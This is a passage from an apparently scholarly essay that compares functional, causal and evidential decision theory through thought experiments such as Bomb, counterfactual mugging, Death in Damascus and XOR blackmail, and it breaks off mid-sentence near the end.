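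Bentham's Bulldog argues that each theory's supporters can say it gets the most utility of the kind they think matters, so that claim can't be used to choose between the theories. Demski replies that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for problems they will face later, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep theirs.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses this test as "self-recommendation", a term he takes from Brian Skyrms. EDT fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem. Before seeing the boxes, an EDT agent would prefer to be someone who takes only box B whatever they see, but after seeing them, the agent takes both.

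EDT's followers might say that this problem rewards irrationality, but they can't say that about a case Meacham takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether they will win or lose it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because after hearing "win" they would rather win $2 than $1, and after hearing "lose" they would rather lose $1 than $2. They can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while an agent who always bets on the Yankees can expect to win $7. When the second agent hears "lose", they still bet on the Yankees and lose $2, although they know that a losing bet on the Red Sox would cost only $1.

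CDT agents also bet on the Yankees every time, because the predictor's reports have no effect on who wins. So they, like FDT agents, stick to a bet after learning that it will lose. But a CDT agent thinks each bet is the better act when making it, and does not think that taking Left is the better act when Left contains a bomb.

### A gambler who can still withdraw

Demski judges a choice by the expected utility of its policy, under the probabilities that define the problem. By this standard, which he calls prior-optimality, the FDT agent does best, even though it burns in Bomb. The agent who takes Left is like a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour and lost. The loss doesn't show that accepting the bet was a mistake. Vaniver, a commenter who works at MIRI, similarly says that when a plane crashes, nobody calls the passengers morons for having boarded it.

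Both comparisons justify a choice that someone made before knowing the result and can no longer take back. The agent in Bomb has not yet chosen a box. A closer comparison is a passenger who sees a wing fall off while the plane is still at the gate, but stays seated because flying is safe on average. Even if it was sensible to board, the passenger should now get off.

Vaniver has a better comparison, in which the gambler has lost but not yet paid. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, putting up $2 against the agent's $1. Nobody can force a loser to pay, but the predictor pays a winning agent only if she forecasts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. One who would refuse to pay can expect to gain nothing, because they keep their dollar when they lose and collect nothing when they win. An agent who has just lost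 can keep the dollar without penalty, and under Guaranteed Payoffs they should. But then agents who follow the principle can never profit from such a bet, however good the odds.

This is a drawback of the principle. It is less clear that the example supports taking Left, because the loser accepted a bet, and most people think someone who accepts a bet ought to pay if they lose. The agent in Bomb did not agree to anything. The predictor made her forecast without asking the agent, who may never have thought about bombs and boxes before seeing the note.

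Demski also says that when the agent decides on a strategy, FDT gives the situation in Bomb a weight of only a trillion-trillionth. That is the right weight for someone planning in advance. But nearly all the remaining weight goes to situations in which Left is empty, and an agent looking at the bomb knows that they are not in one of those.

The other situations would matter if other people were in them. Suppose that 10^24 people each enter such a room, and someone has to choose one rule for them all. A rule of taking Left saves each of them $100 and kills about one person, whose death is at least part of an arrangement that benefits many others. But in Bomb, the agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody gets the $100. FDT's supporters can reply that an agent who stops counting the other situations as soon as they see a bomb will, for that reason, almost always see one. This is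 true, and it is a good reason to want to be a different kind of agent before the predictor makes her forecast, but it does not show that someone already in front of the bomb has a reason to take Left.

MacAskill also tries to show that prior-optimality gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by the probabilities they started with, yet they should obviously eat the hummus.

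Demski replies that this overlooks the policies that respond to the tasting. Suppose the agent was initially 70% sure they preferred avocado, and that the sandwich they prefer is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 4. A policy of always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, while choosing whichever they turn out to prefer is worth 10. So even by the original probabilities, an agent who discovers that they prefer hummus should eat hummus. Nothing in the case depends on how the agent would respond to the taste, so UDT agents act just as they would if they had conditioned on the taste. Demski's reply succeeds, but all the theories recommend hummus, so the case doesn't support FDT either.

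### The best strategy and the best move

Demski compares FDT and CDT to two standards in game theory. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where they might have to move. One standard requires only that the strategy be best for the whole game, while the other also requires it to remain best from each later point onwards. Game theorists call the part of a game that begins at such a point a subgame, so Demski calls this extra requirement subgame-optimality.

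We can draw Bomb as a tree for a single player. The simulated agent sees a bomb and takes Left or Right. Then chance determines whether the predictor reads the result correctly. If the predictor records Left, the real agent finds an empty box and pays nothing. If the predictor records Right, the real agent sees a bomb and has to choose. The player cannot tell whether they are the simulated or the real agent, so a strategy must give the same act in both places.

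The best strategy for the whole tree is Left, by the calculation given earlier. But if we start from the real agent's choice and treat the simulation's choice as over, Right is better. According to Demski, FDT recommends the strategy that is best overall, and CDT recommends what remains best from the later point. (The term "subgame" fits only loosely here, because by the usual definition a subgame cannot begin where the player might really be somewhere else in the tree.)

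The tree lets us define prior-optimality precisely without imagining a computation having a different output. But it cannot determine which standard a rational agent should meet. Someone who agrees with MacAskill can accept every number in the tree and still say the agent should make the best move available now.

A 2026 retelling of Bomb makes the predictor a second player with a reason for what she does. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but she has wasted her effort and risks police attention. So, as in mechanical blackmail, she attacks only companies she expects to pay. If she mistakenly attacks one that refuses, it loses its data.

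In situations like this, game theorists worry about whether a player's plan is credible. Once the extortionist has encrypted the data, paying is the company's best move. If she expects it to pay, she attacks. A company that could guarantee its refusal would be safe. The ultimatum game has a similar structure. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Responders often reject very unequal splits, although this costs them money, and proposers learn to offer more.

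Taking Left seems less strange when we compare it to refusing to pay a ransom, which many people regard as a sensible policy. But real companies that refuse may discourage later attacks on themselves and others, and MacAskill removed such benefits from Bomb. To make the cases match, suppose the company is the last one on earth, the extortionist is dead, and a machine will restore the data for $100. It is then much harder to see why the company should refuse to pay.

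### From a useful commitment to a rational act

Followers of all the theories agree that, if the predictor's failure rate is low enough, an agent who can bind themselves to taking Left before the prediction should do so. They disagree about what an agent who never bound themselves should do.

MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately. Under his global expected utility theory, anything, including an act, a character trait or a rule, can be compared with its alternatives by expected utility. He prefers the causal version of the theory. The right disposition can then lead to a wrong act. For example, someone who will often have the chance to cooperate with people who can judge their character should be a cooperative person, even if a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog similarly distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones.

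Demski replies that we can also evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm when its input is a bomb in Left. If changing that output would also change what the predictor's simulation does, then Left is the best output even on a causal evaluation. MacAskill would then have to say that Left is the best output and the worst act, even though the agent takes a box by producing an output. These judgements are consistent, because the output and the act have different effects. But the agent can take only one box, so they have to know which evaluation to follow. MacAskill's answer is to follow the evaluation of the act and take Right.

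His causal version also doesn't favor a disposition that the agent acquires too late to affect the forecast. Meacham illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind themselves still takes both boxes, because nothing they do can cause her to fill box B. Likewise, committing to Left in Bomb after the predictor has made her forecast cannot change that forecast.

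The glitter-bomb retelling of Bomb mentioned earlier comes from another attempt at reconciliation, called commitment theory. The proposal is that FDT's supporters should stop claiming that taking Left is rational, and that everyone should instead commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. An agent who has made this commitment acts like an FDT agent. In the story, the agent sees the bomb, wants to take Right and reaches for it, but finds that they cannot betray their past self.

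This is a believable description of how someone might come to take Left, but it doesn't show that taking Left is rational. If the commitment has made the agent unable to take Right, they no longer have a choice, and decision theory has no advice to give. If they could still take Right, the fact that the commitment was once worth making doesn't settle whether they should. The agent may care more about being loyal to their past self than about staying alive, but then CDT also recommends Left, because Left gets them what they care about most.

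The philosopher Edward McClennen defends keeping to plans in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He contrasts sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will want later and avoid plans they would abandon, with resolute choosers, who let an earlier plan guide later choices. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he argues that sophisticated choosers sometimes do worse however events turn out, for example by paying someone else for a service they could have performed themselves.

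But McClennen's argument is about a different kind of agent. As he explains in *Connections*, another chapter of the book, resolute choice is meant to help people who evaluate options in ways that do not fit standard expected utility theory. The agent in Bomb can evaluate everything in the standard way and still face the conflict, because the forecast creates it. Resolute choice also requires a plan made in advance, which someone who first thinks about Bomb when they see the bomb does not have.

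Meacham does not rely on the earlier plan. He starts from a puzzle that Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she is always better off accepting the next one. She accepts them all and ends up at −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

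Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that this shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, and not that standard decision theory is wrong. Meacham disagrees. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, with more options, and her doing well there does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster here. He proposes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. They choose the strategy s with the highest value of

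Σ P₀(w if s) × U₀(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. This is almost the same as UDT's formula. Meacham leaves open whether to read the "if" causally or evidentially, and does not mention algorithms.

On the evidential reading, agents take Left in Bomb if the failure rate is low enough. Meacham considers the natural objection that agents should act on their present probabilities, not their initial ones. He replies that if "should" means maximising expected utility in the usual way, the objection assumes the standard theory. He holds that a theory of acting on initial probabilities is justified to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. By that test, Eve's case supports the theory and Bomb counts against it. He admits that it has other counterintuitive results. For example, it recommends that an alcoholic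 go to a bar because the best strategy is to enjoy the atmosphere without drinking, even if she expects to give in and drink.

Meacham's point that binding changes the problem also creates a difficulty for his own proposal. If what Eve would do with extra options does not excuse the standard theory's advice to her, it is not obvious why agents without such options should base their choices on what they would have done with them.

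This step seems most natural in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing more by paying the driver, so under Guaranteed Payoffs they should not pay. Several of MacAskill's commenters treat this as a counterexample to the principle, because a hitchhiker who reasons this way will probably be left in the desert.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but this may be because the hitchhiker made a promise and owes the driver their life. To remove these reasons, suppose that the hitchhiker was unconscious, that the driver scanned their brain to predict what they would do, and that she rescues only people who would later burn $1,000 in an empty room. The hitchhiker wakes up in the city and learns all this. Committing to burn the money would have been just as useful as committing to pay the driver, but it is much less obvious that burning it is now rational. This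 case has the same structure as the leg-cutting case, with a smaller loss.

Even if the hitchhiker should burn the money, it doesn't follow that the agent in Bomb should take Left. The hitchhiker is alive because of their policy, but an agent whose policy is to take Left, and who finds a bomb there, has gained nothing from that policy.

In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) discusses David Gauthier's related view that we should stay true to a disposition if its past benefits outweigh its future costs. Parfit finds this somewhat appealing for promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden. He finds it much less appealing for a disposition to ignore threats. Even if ignoring threats once saved someone's life, he sees no reason for that person to keep ignoring them when doing so will be fatal.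 In Bomb, the disposition has not even saved the agent's life, so someone could accept Gauthier's view and still take Right.

### When the coin falls badly

In Bomb, two things have gone wrong for an agent who takes Left. The predictor has made a mistake, and the agent is in a situation where their policy harms them and has not benefited them. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where only the second has gone wrong. It stipulates that the predictor is completely trustworthy and that the agent had no chance to commit themselves before the coin toss. When the predictor asks for $100, it has made no mistake, and the coin has landed on the side where the agent's policy loses money.

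| Case | How often an agent with FDT's or UDT's policy gets here | Has the policy benefited them? | Has the predictor failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | 99% | Yes | No |
| Leg-cutting, after waking | 99.9% | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual mugging, asked for $100 | 50% | No | No |
| Bomb, with a bomb in Left | 1 in a trillion trillion | No | Yes |

Someone who refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging does so because the $10,000 was available only in an outcome that did not occur. By the same reasoning, they should take Right in Bomb, whatever the predictor's failure rate. In the mugging, they cannot object that the predictor was wrong about them or that the situation was too improbable to plan for. The failed prediction makes Bomb more dramatic, but the basic disagreement remains without it.

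Some people would pay because they think the coin landed the other way in another branch of the universe, where someone like them gets the $10,000. Nesov rules this out by specifying that the coin gives the same result in nearly every branch, so almost nobody receives the money. UDT agents pay anyway. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the answer under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory seems undefined.

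One of Nesov's commenters suggests a more familiar case. A company sells lottery tickets for $100 each, with one prize of $10,000, and only two tickets are left. The seller calls while you are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Another commenter says you owe it to him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have ordinary reasons to pay Bob that do not apply to the predictor, since he is a friend who did you a favour and you may want him to do so again.

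A symmetric version gives a stronger argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if she forecasts that the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay on either side always gains $9,900. A CDT agent never pays, because paying now cannot change what the predictor forecast about the other side, and so never receives the $10,000. The policy of paying doesn't lose on either side, which makes this case less like Bomb, where the agent who follows the policy burns.

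Paying in the original case is not the best policy if the agent is also likely to meet predictors who reward refusal. Another commenter imagines a rival predictor who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose an agent will meet the rival with probability p and the first predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth an average of (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

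Suppose that p was one half, and that the agent meets the first predictor. If they choose by the probabilities they held before the meeting, they refuse. If they choose by those they held after meeting her but before the coin landed, they pay. Both choices are prior-optimal, but relative to different priors. In a thought experiment, Demski can take the probabilities from the description of the problem. Meacham considers using the first probabilities the agent ever had, but finds that arbitrary, and prefers those the agent ought to have with no evidence. An agent in real life would have to decide how much of their knowledge to set aside before working out which policy was best.

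## Does causal decision theory also imagine worlds in which the predictor fails?

Critics of FDT object that an agent looking at a bomb should not base its choice on worlds in which the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection against CDT under the name "the problem of impossible interventions".

Suppose everyone knows that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect. A CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had they taken only box B, the agent says they would have got nothing, because box B was empty. But in the world the agent is describing, the predictor forecast that the agent would take both boxes and the agent took one, so a predictor the agent knows to be perfect has made a mistake. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, box B would really have been full if the agent had taken only that box.

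Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's suppositions have a similar defect. When an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter considers refusing to pay, it supposes a world in which the letter probably never came. "Both hypotheticals contain impossibilities," they write. CDT agents suppose that their act does not match the forecast, and FDT agents suppose that they have seen something other than what they saw. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only difference is a practical one, that FDT agents end up richer.

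In Bomb, CDT's supposition departs less from the facts than FDT's. A CDT agent who takes Right thinks that they would have burned if they had taken Left. That would require the predictor to have failed, which is extremely improbable but possible, because her failure rate is above zero. An FDT agent who considers Left supposes that the box is almost certainly empty, although they can see that it isn't. EDT agents don't use counterfactuals, but they agree with CDT agents about Left, because taking a box with a bomb in it proves the forecast wrong. The charge of impossible interventions is therefore much weaker in Bomb than in Newcomb's problem, where the agent cannot see what the predictor did.

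### What a counterfactual holds fixed

Causal theorists reply that an agent can suppose something without believing it. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) say that a person weighing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if they performed it. To answer, the person holds fixed whatever the act does not affect. The answer may describe a world that the person thinks very unlikely.

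We often imagine improbable outcomes when we consider what would have happened if we had acted differently. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Someone offers to sell you lottery ticket 17. You decline, then watch the draw on television and see 17 win. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket. The draw came after your decision and was a matter of chance, but you hold its result fixed because buying a ticket would not have affected it. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might not have won, because the machine helped produce the result. When you say that you would have won, you are imagining a very improbable outcome of buying a ticket, without believing that people who buy tickets usually win.

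It also helps to separate two kinds of conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false unless there was a second assassin waiting. Similarly, a CDT agent who is nearly sure that they will take both boxes can be about 99% confident of each of these:

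- If I take only box B, the predictor forecast that I would.
- If I were to take only box B, I would find it empty.

One conditional is about what the agent would learn from their act, and the other is about what the act would cause. An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses by the second conditional and has no false belief about the predictor's reliability.

Most causal decision theorists rely on David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. As Kment explains it, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A happens. Those worlds share our history until A, or until shortly before it. If our laws of nature are deterministic, A comes about through a small breach of them, which Lewis calls a miracle, and everything afterwards obeys the laws again. The forecast came before the choice, so it is the same in all the closest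 worlds.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show how little the formulas differ. Let K stand for the facts that are not causally downstream of the act A, and C for those that are. The CDT value of A is

Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K & A) × U(K & C & A)

where the first sum is over K and the second over C. To get EDT's formula, replace P(K) with P(K | A). FDT's formula looks just like CDT's, except that K now covers only the facts that are not downstream of the agent's decision procedure. The forecast belongs to K for a CDT agent and to C for an FDT agent. So FDT and CDT agents both hold some facts fixed, and they disagree about whether the forecast is one of them.

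### When the past would have been different

There are other ways to understand counterfactuals besides Lewis's. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2021) gives the example of two people talking on a high roof with no safety net below. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they were to jump, there would be a net. Both seem to be right. The second speaker is backtracking, or reasoning from an act to what must have been different beforehand for the act to occur.

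Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, uses backtracking to defend taking one box. Which worlds count as closest is partly up to us. If we give priority to keeping the predictor right, then in the closest world where the agent takes only box B, the predictor forecast this and the box holds a million. The agent can then follow Gibbard and Harper's advice to ask what would happen if they performed each act, and still take one box. Craig also defends taking one box, and connects this with the view that God's past knowledge depends counterfactually on people's later choices.

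*Two-boxing is irrational* objects that Lewis's reading is hard to reconcile with English. It points out that if the past stays fixed, either "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" or "If I were to take both, the predictor would have predicted it" must be false, even if the predictor is never wrong. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, concludes that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

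John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking conditionals, and that taking both boxes would still be better whatever box B contains. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, finds the argument ingenious but unsuccessful. Carlson reports the more usual view that the right choice depends on whether the forecast would have been different.

English allows both readings, so usage doesn't settle which one to use when making a decision. Someone on a roof deciding whether to jump obviously needs the first, because nobody puts up nets under exactly those people who are going to jump. If somebody reliably did, the second reading would be more relevant to the decision. The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) prefers Horgan's construal of the problem but holds that it would be irrational to believe that one is in such a situation.

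Backtracking is also harder in Bomb. If the agent had taken Left, either the predictor would have been wrong or there would have been no bomb. A backtracker who holds that the predictor would still have been right must suppose that a bomb they can see isn't there. One-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb problem never have to do this, because box B is closed.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, conclude that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers take the predictor's accuracy as given and assume they choose how likely they are to take each option. Two-boxers assume they choose those probabilities independently of the forecast. These assumptions are incompatible. For example, if an agent takes both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the forecast was, the predictor cannot always be right. The conflict arises for nearly any level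 of accuracy, so Wolpert and Benford call stipulating a perfect predictor a red herring.

A causal theorist can reject this description. They can agree that the choice and the forecast are correlated, perhaps because both result from the agent's character, while denying that the choice affects the forecast. In their calculation, they treat the two as independent only within a supposition.

### Death in Damascus

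The reply explains how a CDT agent can hold consistent beliefs, but it does not show whether suppositions of this kind lead to good choices. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they do not, using a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him.

In the version with numbers, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be and goes there. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus, since they will die in either city and staying saves $1,000. An EDT agent also stays.

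For a CDT agent, let p be the probability that they will stay, and therefore also the probability that Death will be in Damascus. Because they hold Death's location fixed, the two acts are worth

Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the agent is 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so they decide to flee. But once they are 90% sure of fleeing, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing only $99,000, which gives them a reason to stay after all.

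Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for this to end. The agent can flee while still believing that they will stay, keep revising their beliefs until Death arrives, give up after some number of revisions, or settle into a state of uncertainty about what they will do. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, recommends the last. The agent stops when the two acts seem equally good, which happens when

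(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The solution is p = 0.5005, so the agent stays with probability 50.05% and flees with probability 49.95%. They choose using a source of pseudorandomness that Death can predict but they cannot. Each act now seems to be worth $499,500, but the agent will certainly die, and nearly half the time they will also have wasted $1,000 by fleeing.

Now someone offers the agent, for $1, a random coin that even Death cannot predict. (This requires giving up the deterministic world in which Yudkowsky and Soares first set the problem.) An agent who lets the coin decide has an even chance of surviving and an even chance of paying to flee, so tossing it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. (The paper gives $500,500, but its payoffs imply $499,500.) The CDT agent already assigns exactly this value to each act, so they refuse to pay the dollar.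 An EDT or FDT agent compares $499,499, the value of tossing the coin minus its price, with the $0 they expect from staying, and buys the coin.

Causal theorists have long accepted the instability. Gibbard and Harper say that whatever the man decides, he will have reason to wish he had decided otherwise, and that perhaps some problems are like that. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek writes as a causal theorist and grants only for the sake of argument that staying is right. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether CDT's verdict here is a problem.

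Refusing the coin is harder to defend. The agent believes they will certainly die without it and have an even chance of living with it. They refuse it only because they evaluate each act as though Death might be wrong about it.

### A letter about termites

EDT has a case of its own that seems as bad. XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, begins with a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also forecasts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true:

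- there are no termites, and the agent would pay
- there are termites, and the agent would not pay

The letter explains this rule. The agent receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

Paying has no effect on whether the agent has termites, but it would be evidence that there are none. If the predictor never errs, an agent who has the letter and pays has no termites and loses $1,000, while one who refuses has termites and loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent compares these two losses and pays. According to the tickle defence, noticing their own inclinations helps EDT agents in the gum case. It does not help them here, because they pay even if they know themselves perfectly well.

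They would pay a fallible predictor too. Suppose that the prior chance of termites is 1% and that her forecast is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who receives the letter and pays has about a 0.01% chance of termites and an expected loss of about $1,102, compared with 50% and $500,000 for someone who receives it and refuses.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent holds fixed whether there are termites, so paying costs it $1,000 more whatever their probability. The FDT agent compares policies before the letter arrives, as in the earlier blackmail case. With the same figures, termites cost $10,000 on average under either policy. An agent who would pay receives the letter 98.02% of the time, so that policy costs $980.20 more on average than refusing.

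Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking an agent who has received the letter, and has termites, what would have happened if the agent had paid. An FDT agent says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. A CDT agent says that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and it would have been $1,000 poorer. The CDT agent is imagining a world in which a predictor who never errs has made an error. This does no harm here, because it leads the CDT agent to the right choice. Imagining an impossible world is therefore not always a sign that an agent is choosing badly.

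Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail shows EDT recommending that people hide from bad news, but they prefer a case without a predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that it is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he always makes the same choice. If he never pays, seeing red should make him 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If he always pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying, although this only makes the bad news less informative. They acknowledge that the argument fails on one disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is.

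### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

An agent who refuses the coin in Damascus misses an opportunity. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a case in which a CDT agent pays to enter a bet it should expect to lose.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of holding $3, so buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT agents buy nothing.

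A CDT agent values each box using the probability that it is full, as estimated before taking account of their own choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted they would take the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted they would take neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The agent therefore expects buying that box to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so they buy it. Once they have paid, they agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

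In the second case, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday they will follow CDT and buy a box, at an expected loss of $0.25. On Monday, they treat Tuesday's choice as an event to predict, so they pay the $0.20. They would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* makes a related argument that a bookmaker can exploit CDT agents whose causal expectations differ from their conditional ones.

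Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal theorist might give, including that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If her predictions are 55% accurate, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller expects to gain 5.5 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost against humans, over about 2.2 million rounds.

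The buyer might toss a coin to decide between the boxes, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin. A seller who can see the buyer tossing one could also respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT would advise against it.

Another reply is that CDT is not meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They think few decision theorists will find the reply attractive, since the case resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

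A causal theorist could also defend the Monday payment. In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents choose differently before and after the forecast for a good reason, since they can affect it only beforehand. But in the seller's scheme, the predictor has already made its forecast by Monday. Nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday; Tuesday's choice merely becomes the present one.

One way to revise CDT to avoid the losses is to allow only acts that still look best once the agent knows they will perform them, but none of the buyer's options passes this test. If the buyer knows they will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. If they know they will buy one box, the other looks better. Another revision has the agent choose a whole policy on Monday, which prevents the payment of $0.20 but makes no difference when there is only one choice.

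Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss a version of CDT in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so the buyer buys neither. This buyer can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Bradley, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, argues that agents with such imprecise beliefs need not accept one of every pair of complementary bets. The ordinary CDT agent is trapped because it must accept one.

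Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. I expect many causal theorists would dispute "devastating", but the example does show that holding the forecast fixed can cost an agent money they could easily have kept. It doesn't show that an agent should take Left in Bomb. The seller's scheme depends on closed boxes. If the buyer could look inside, they would take a full box and leave with a $2 profit. The case also supports EDT as much as FDT, and EDT agents take Right in Bomb.

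### When the past and the laws fix the act

If the laws of nature are deterministic, a CDT agent's suppositions conflict with the past or the laws even when there is no predictor. The laws and yesterday's state of the world allow only one act today, so any other act would require a different past or a violation of the laws. Gallow observes that standard theories of counterfactuals must accept one of these consequences, though both seem wrong when we hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't affect. Gallow offers an account meant to avoid both.

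Yudkowsky and Soares use determinism to defend FDT against the complaint that its followers believe they can control mathematics. A deterministic CDT agent chooses by imagining several acts, though it can perform only one, just as an FDT agent imagines several outputs of a procedure that can return only one. They argue that if the FDT agent is deluded about what it controls, so is the CDT agent.

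The philosopher Arif Ahmed has used determinism to argue against CDT. In a case that Kment discusses, an agent is certain that determinism is true and must either raise their arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on D, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
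| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If the agent raises their arm, D is false and they lose $1. If they keep it down, D is true and they win $1. These are the only possible results, so it seems obvious that they should keep it down. But D is about the past and the actual laws, which the agent cannot affect. A CDT agent therefore gives D the same probability c whichever act they consider, and values raising the arm at 11c − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11c − 10. Raising it seems $9 better whatever c is, so they raise it and lose $1. The state of the world yesterday plays the role of a perfect predictor, and the CDT agent's calculation includes cases in which that predictor has failed.

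In Ahmed's second case, an agent is confident that a deterministic principle L is a law. They can assert L or deny it, and they get one unit of utility for saying something true. Suppose they are 90% confident of L, and equally likely to assert or deny it whether or not it holds. On Lewis's account, if L holds and the agent asserts it, a denial would have required a small miracle, which would have broken L and made the denial true. If L holds and the agent denies it, an assertion would likewise have been false. Assuming that L would be false whatever they said if it is false now, an assertion would be true with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and a denial with probability 45% + 10% = 55%. Under CDT, the agent should therefore deny L, despite being 90% confident of it.

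A causal theorist could keep the laws fixed and let the past vary instead. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment changes the first bet so that it concerns what the laws imply about the world's actual state yesterday. Keeping the laws fixed then also fixes whether the bet is true, so the agent raises their arm again.

Kment proposes that agents should hold on to every fact they cannot affect, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. The result combines EDT and CDT:

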